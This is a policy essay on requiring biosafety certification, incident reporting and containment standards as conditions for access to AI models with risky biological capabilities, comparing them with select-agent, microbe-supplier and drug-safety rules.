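One of GovAI's four priority proposals for improving biosafety as AI spreads through biology is to require customers to provide biosafety certifications or assurances before they can use AI models whose biological capabilities are risky enough to need managed access. The same would apply to other restricted tools that could cause biological harm. The developer would enforce the condition, because it controls the accounts. An accreditation body, an independent biosafety professional or someone else who can visit laboratories would have to do the certifying. They could check that biosafety cabinets had passed a recent test, that staff had training and that someone reviewed hazardous projects.

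"Certifications or assurances" could mean anything from a full inspection to a signed letter. If developers accepted letters, the condition would be little more than the attestations OpenAI already uses for security. A certificate could also fail to cover the work being done, for example if a laboratory certified for BSL-2 used the model to help it switch to an agent that needs BSL-3. The developer might notice, because the customer would be asking about the new agent. OpenAI's reviewers already compare customers' questions with their approved projects, and they could also compare those questions with the laboratory's certified biosafety level.

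GovAI also wants a central registry of incidents and near misses involving AI and biology, with a shared taxonomy for classifying them. The registry would build on existing systems such as the Federal Select Agent Program, but would include more laboratories and cover work that uses AI. The taxonomy matters because an accident may follow wrong advice from a model, a missing warning, or good advice that a technician ignored. A developer can correct the first two by changing its model, but has much less power over the third.

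A registry would fail if laboratories didn't know or didn't mention that someone had used AI. Even complete reports could mislead if nobody recorded how much laboratory work used AI. Suppose 1,000 projects produce 100 incident reports, 40 of them from projects that used AI. If 500 projects used AI, 8% of those had an incident, compared with 12% of the rest, and AI looks safer. If only 200 used AI, 20% of those had an incident, compared with 7.5% of the rest, and AI looks more dangerous. Developers could help because they can estimate how many customers use their models for laboratory work.

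GovAI proposes that insurers, funders and investors consider biosafety standards in their due diligence, the checks they make before committing money. An insurer could ask for test records for safety cabinets, and an investor could insist that a company appoint a safety officer. Such requirements could reach a start-up that takes no federal money, because it still needs private money.

Some funders already do something similar for biosecurity. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is building biosecurity into its AI-based Pandemic Preparedness Engine from the outset. It says funders usually address risks after the technology exists. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders reward managed access instead of requiring it, by offering cheap or free computing to developers of biological AI tools who follow its procedures. Funders could make a similar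 offer to laboratories that meet biosafety standards.

Insurers may struggle to tell careful laboratories from careless ones, because serious infections are too rare at any one company to show up in its claims. They might exclude infections from their policies, which would protect them without making laboratories safer. Investors may know little about biosafety and want quick results. Hobbyists may not have an insurer or an investor.

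For self-driving laboratories, GovAI proposes physical containment standards with stop conditions that specify when an experiment should halt for review. These might include a loss of airflow in a sealed enclosure or a culture volume above the approved limit. Regulators or standards bodies could write the standards, and equipment makers and laboratory operators would have to apply them. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for AI-driven laboratories, similarly halts all activity when conditions become unsafe and resumes only after someone has fixed the problem. It also enforces decontamination sequences and has robots clean themselves between operations.

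The standard would have to specify how to stop safely, since a robot that halts halfway through a run may leave live virus exposed. Staff might also disable alarms that go off too often. And operators could go elsewhere. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that securing cloud laboratories may not be enough if synthesis requests can go to unregulated, decentralised hardware. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) adds that governance already lags behind capability, and that networks of automated laboratories widen the gap.

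Developers have more influence over laboratories where their AI agents run the equipment than over ordinary laboratories. A developer could refuse to connect its agent to a laboratory that lacks the required stop conditions. Few operators could carry on as before without the agent, at least until they had replaced it.

### Suppliers that already set conditions

Companies that supply hazardous products also depend on customers they can't supervise. The tightest American rules in biology cover select agents. With some exceptions, *§ 121.16 Transfers*, in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR), allows a laboratory to transfer one only to a person or organisation registered to possess, use or transfer it. CDC or the agriculture department's inspection service must authorise the transfer beforehand. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Transfer Guidance* requires a form even when both sides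 are registered.

The sender of a listed agent doesn't have to inspect the recipient's laboratory, because federal inspectors already do that as part of registration. An AI developer could likewise accept registration as evidence of biosafety. But this would help with few of the developer's customers, because registration covers work with listed agents and only 230 organisations were registered in 2024.

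Commercial suppliers of less dangerous microbes ask about biosafety themselves. ATCC (2015), a large American collection of cells and microbes, requires customers applying for an account to complete a section on biosafety level. ZeptoMetrix, another supplier, has customers confirm their biosafety level every year. On its *Laboratory Biosafety Level Acknowledgement*, they name their biosafety officer and tick a box to declare that the facility receiving the shipment follows the recommended practices, training, equipment and design for that level. This is attestation, but it concerns the particular building where the microbes will arrive, whereas OpenAI's published conditions mostly concern the institution.

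American drug regulation also uses conditions of access. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require doctors or pharmacies to obtain certification before they prescribe or dispense an unusually risky drug. Isotretinoin, an acne medicine, can cause severe birth defects, so its safety programme requires a patient who could become pregnant to have a negative pregnancy test before a certified pharmacy may supply it. The test is recent and directly relevant to the harm, and a pharmacist can withhold the next supply if it is missing. A two-year-old laboratory certificate would be much weaker evidence that a biosafety cabinet works today.

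Suppliers of microbes have two advantages over AI developers. First, they know which microbe they are supplying. ATCC grades its products by biosafety level (*Biosafety Level*, 2015), so it can compare a product's grade with the level a customer declares. Advice about sick cells has no such grade, because the same advice may apply to a vaccine strain and to a deadly pathogen, so a developer would have to grade the customer's project instead. Second, dangerous microbes are harder to replace than advice, which a customer may be able to get from another model, a manual or a colleague.

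### Evidence that conditions change practice

There is some evidence that such rules work, but it comes mainly from the select agent rules, which are backed by inspections and legal penalties. *Catching bugs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the Federal Select Agent Program as a possible model for regulating AI and tentatively concludes that the programme "seems like it has had a positive impact". The programme's own record of no deaths from listed agents in regulated laboratories since 2003 fits this view. But registration, inspections, transfer rules and penalties all apply together, so the record can't show what a condition on supply would achieve alone.

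Conditions of access clearly can change what institutions put on paper. Virginia Tech removed *Brucella* from its registration when the bacteria came off the select agent list, but this does not show that anyone handled them less carefully afterwards. The forms from ATCC and ZeptoMetrix are even weaker evidence of a change in practice. They show that a supplier can ask customers about containment and stay in business, but not that any laboratory bought a better biosafety cabinet as a result.

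Even a check before each supply can fail, as some patients have become pregnant while taking isotretinoin despite the programme. A developer that introduced biosafety conditions should therefore measure their effect, for instance by asking certifiers how many applicants had to fix something before they passed. Better still, it could introduce the conditions for some customers first and have safety officers count handling errors both among them and among those still waiting.

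### An infected technician and the EU's reporting rules

To improve its conditions of access, a developer would also need to hear about accidents. The EU's Code of Practice already commits its signatories to report serious incidents involving their most advanced models. A single technician's infection is too small to fall under the Code's list of systemic risks, but the reporting rules may still cover it. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including one person's death or serious harm to one person's health (European Commission, *Article 3*).

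Suppose a model gives a technician a protocol that wrongly allows a step to be done on the open bench. She follows it on 1 March and breathes in the bacteria she is growing. She goes into hospital on 9 March. On 5 April her supervisor finds the protocol in her chat history and tells the developer.

Under the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer must report serious harm to health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within 10 days. An initial report would be due by 20 April, or by 15 April if she had already died. Both dates are more than six weeks after the infection. The developer would then send updates at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

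The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) helps show which cases might count. It covers a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems and expressly excludes incidents with general-purpose models. But a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, suggests that companies with both duties may use it as a reference point. Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The cause can be indirect, as when a doctor gives the wrong treatment because an AI system misread a scan. The draft excludes incidents due to unexpected use or unexpected user errors.

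If the Commission took the same approach to general-purpose models, the technician's case might come out as follows.

| What happened | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| The protocol wrongly put the step on the open bench, and she needed hospital treatment | Probably, within 15 days |
| The protocol was right, but she ignored its instruction to use the cabinet | Probably not, unless her error was one the developer should have expected |
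| The protocol was right about the cells but never mentioned the cabinet | Unclear, because the model may have worked as intended |
| She had a mild fever and recovered at home | Unclear, because the harm may not be serious |
| She made the same mistake but did not get infected | No, since this is a near miss |

The missing warning is the most awkward case because users are least likely to notice it. The Code calls for developers to consider near misses when they assess risks, but the reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents.

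The developer may never learn of any of these cases. The technician might not connect her illness with a chatbot, and her doctor would have more reason to ask what she had been growing than about her software. If she used the model on her own phone, her employer might not know. The employer would report the infection to the laboratory regulator, if there was one, but might prefer not to tell a company that could end its access. With an open-weight model, there might be no account or log connecting her to the developer.

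The Code requires signatories to look for incidents themselves by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users how to report incidents. The Code suggests gathering user feedback and providing anonymous reporting channels as well. These methods would work better for a widely publicised failure than for a single infection, which may never reach the newspapers and may take years to appear in a journal.

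The developer may also have lost the evidence by the time it hears of the incident. If it kept conversations for only 30 days, Anthropic's default for Mythos 5.2, it would have deleted its copy of the technician's conversation before 5 April. Yet the final report must include a root cause analysis, with the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. The Code acknowledges that such information is often scattered, and that developers may lose or overwrite it before they learn of an incident.

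A condition of access could close part of this gap. OpenAI already requires some biology customers to report unauthorised access within 24 hours. It could also require them to report infections and releases in projects that used its model, and to keep the relevant conversations. Customers wouldn't need to name the infected person. They could break this condition, but a supervisor who knew about the requirement would at least have a reason to check the chat history.

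### A start-up with no biosafety committee

Suppose six people start a company to develop a vaccine from a modified cold virus. They rent a BSL-2 room, take no federal money and use no listed agents, so American law doesn't require them to have a biosafety committee. No one has tested their safety cabinet in three years, and one of their technicians has never had biosafety training. They apply for access to a developer's most capable biology model.

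If the developer relied on attestation, the founder would tick "BSL-2" and might name herself as biosafety officer. She could do this in good faith, because the room was designed for BSL-2 work. The company would get the model within days, but it would still have the same cabinet and the same untrained technician. A more specific form might work better. If the founder had to enter the date of the cabinet's last test, she would have to look it up and might book a new test.

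With third-party certification, an assessor would visit, find the cabinet's old test date and ask who reviews the company's experiments. The company could have the cabinet tested, train the technician and hire an outside committee from one of the firms that offer this service. It would then get the model, after spending perhaps two months and $15,000. The certificate would still be valid if the filter failed the following month, but the technician would at least have been trained.

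If the developer refused access to companies without their own committee, this company would have no obvious way to qualify. It might give up on the vaccine, or switch to another model and keep working in the same room with the same cabinet.

The best policy depends on how many companies improve and how many go elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose 100 start-ups like this one each have a 2% chance of a laboratory infection in a given year, and that fixing their faults would halve that chance.

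| Policy | What the start-ups do | Expected infections a year |
|---|---|---|
| No biosafety condition | All 100 use the model and change nothing | 2.0 |
| Attestation | 10 discover a fault and fix it | 1.9 |
| Third-party certification | 60 fix their faults, and 40 use another model | 1.4 |
| Refusal | 20 abandon their projects, and 80 use another model | 1.6 |

On these numbers, certification does best and stops fewer vaccines than refusal does. But if the companies that left got worse safety advice from their new model and their risk rose to 3.5%, certification would prevent nothing overall and refusal would raise the total to 2.8. Certification would also achieve nothing if the 60 companies only improved their paperwork and their risk stayed at 2%.

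### Objections to biosafety conditions

The worry about paperwork is serious because a certificate has little effect on how people work from day to day. Issues in Science and Technology's *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* criticises American oversight for concentrating on the proposal stage and calls for engaged oversight throughout a research project. A certificate that a developer checks only at the application stage would have the same weakness. Proponents can reply that renewals, unannounced visits and a duty to report infections would extend the check beyond the application.

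The objection about poorer laboratories is harder to answer. The grey zone actors that GovAI worries about are often those least able to pay for certification, so a strict condition could drive away the laboratories it was meant to improve. Exclusion may also be becoming a greater disadvantage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) observed in a 2026 review that new life-science products were concentrating advanced capabilities in managed-access programmes for businesses.

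Regulators have faced this trade-off with medicines. In 2025 the FDA ended a safety programme for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can dangerously lower a patient's white blood cell count. The risk remained, but the FDA expected patients to get the drug more easily without the programme.

Carter and Butchello say that criteria for access should let in anyone with a legitimate use, even in unusual circumstances. In practice, somebody would probably have to pay for the inspections. OpenAI already sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for some biodefence teams, and it or a charitable funder could pay for a small laboratory's cabinet test and training. Paying for these might improve safety more than the condition itself. A developer could also give uncertified laboratories its ordinary models, with good safety advice, and apply the condition only to the few capabilities that justify it.

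Laboratories could also avoid the condition by switching to an open-weight model or to a competitor with easier terms. A common standard would stop domestic competitors from offering easier terms. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, calls for a national standard for access to advanced biological capabilities to replace the current mix of company policies. SecureBio's concern is misuse, but the standard could also cover biosafety. It would not bind companies abroad or recall models that anyone can download. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues for international coordination for similar reasons. Biosafety conditions therefore make most sense for closed models that are well ahead of the alternatives, and developers would have to relax or drop them as other models caught up.

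Finally, a certificate could create false confidence. A laboratory head might postpone a repair because the laboratory has just passed, or an investor might skip the safety questions because a well-known AI company has approved the customer. Certifiers who depend on fees from laboratories also have a reason to be lenient. Virginia is studying a related seal of approval for AI systems, which developers would earn by voluntarily submitting their systems to independent expert bodies. A seal for laboratories would need to state what the assessor had checked and when, such as "BSL-2 cabinet tested in May", because "approved" alone is easier to misread.

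GovAI's broader reply is that better biosafety may reduce the temptation to cut corners under competitive pressure and encourage laboratories to compete on safety. That is plausible if customers and investors can see who meets the standard, but it has not been established. The case for modest conditions is stronger. A developer could ask applicants for a recent cabinet test, training records, a named person who reviews hazardous work and a promise to report infections. A well-run laboratory could meet these conditions with very little effort. The start-up with the old cabinet would learn what it had to fix, and the developer could give it time to do so before deciding whether to refuse access.
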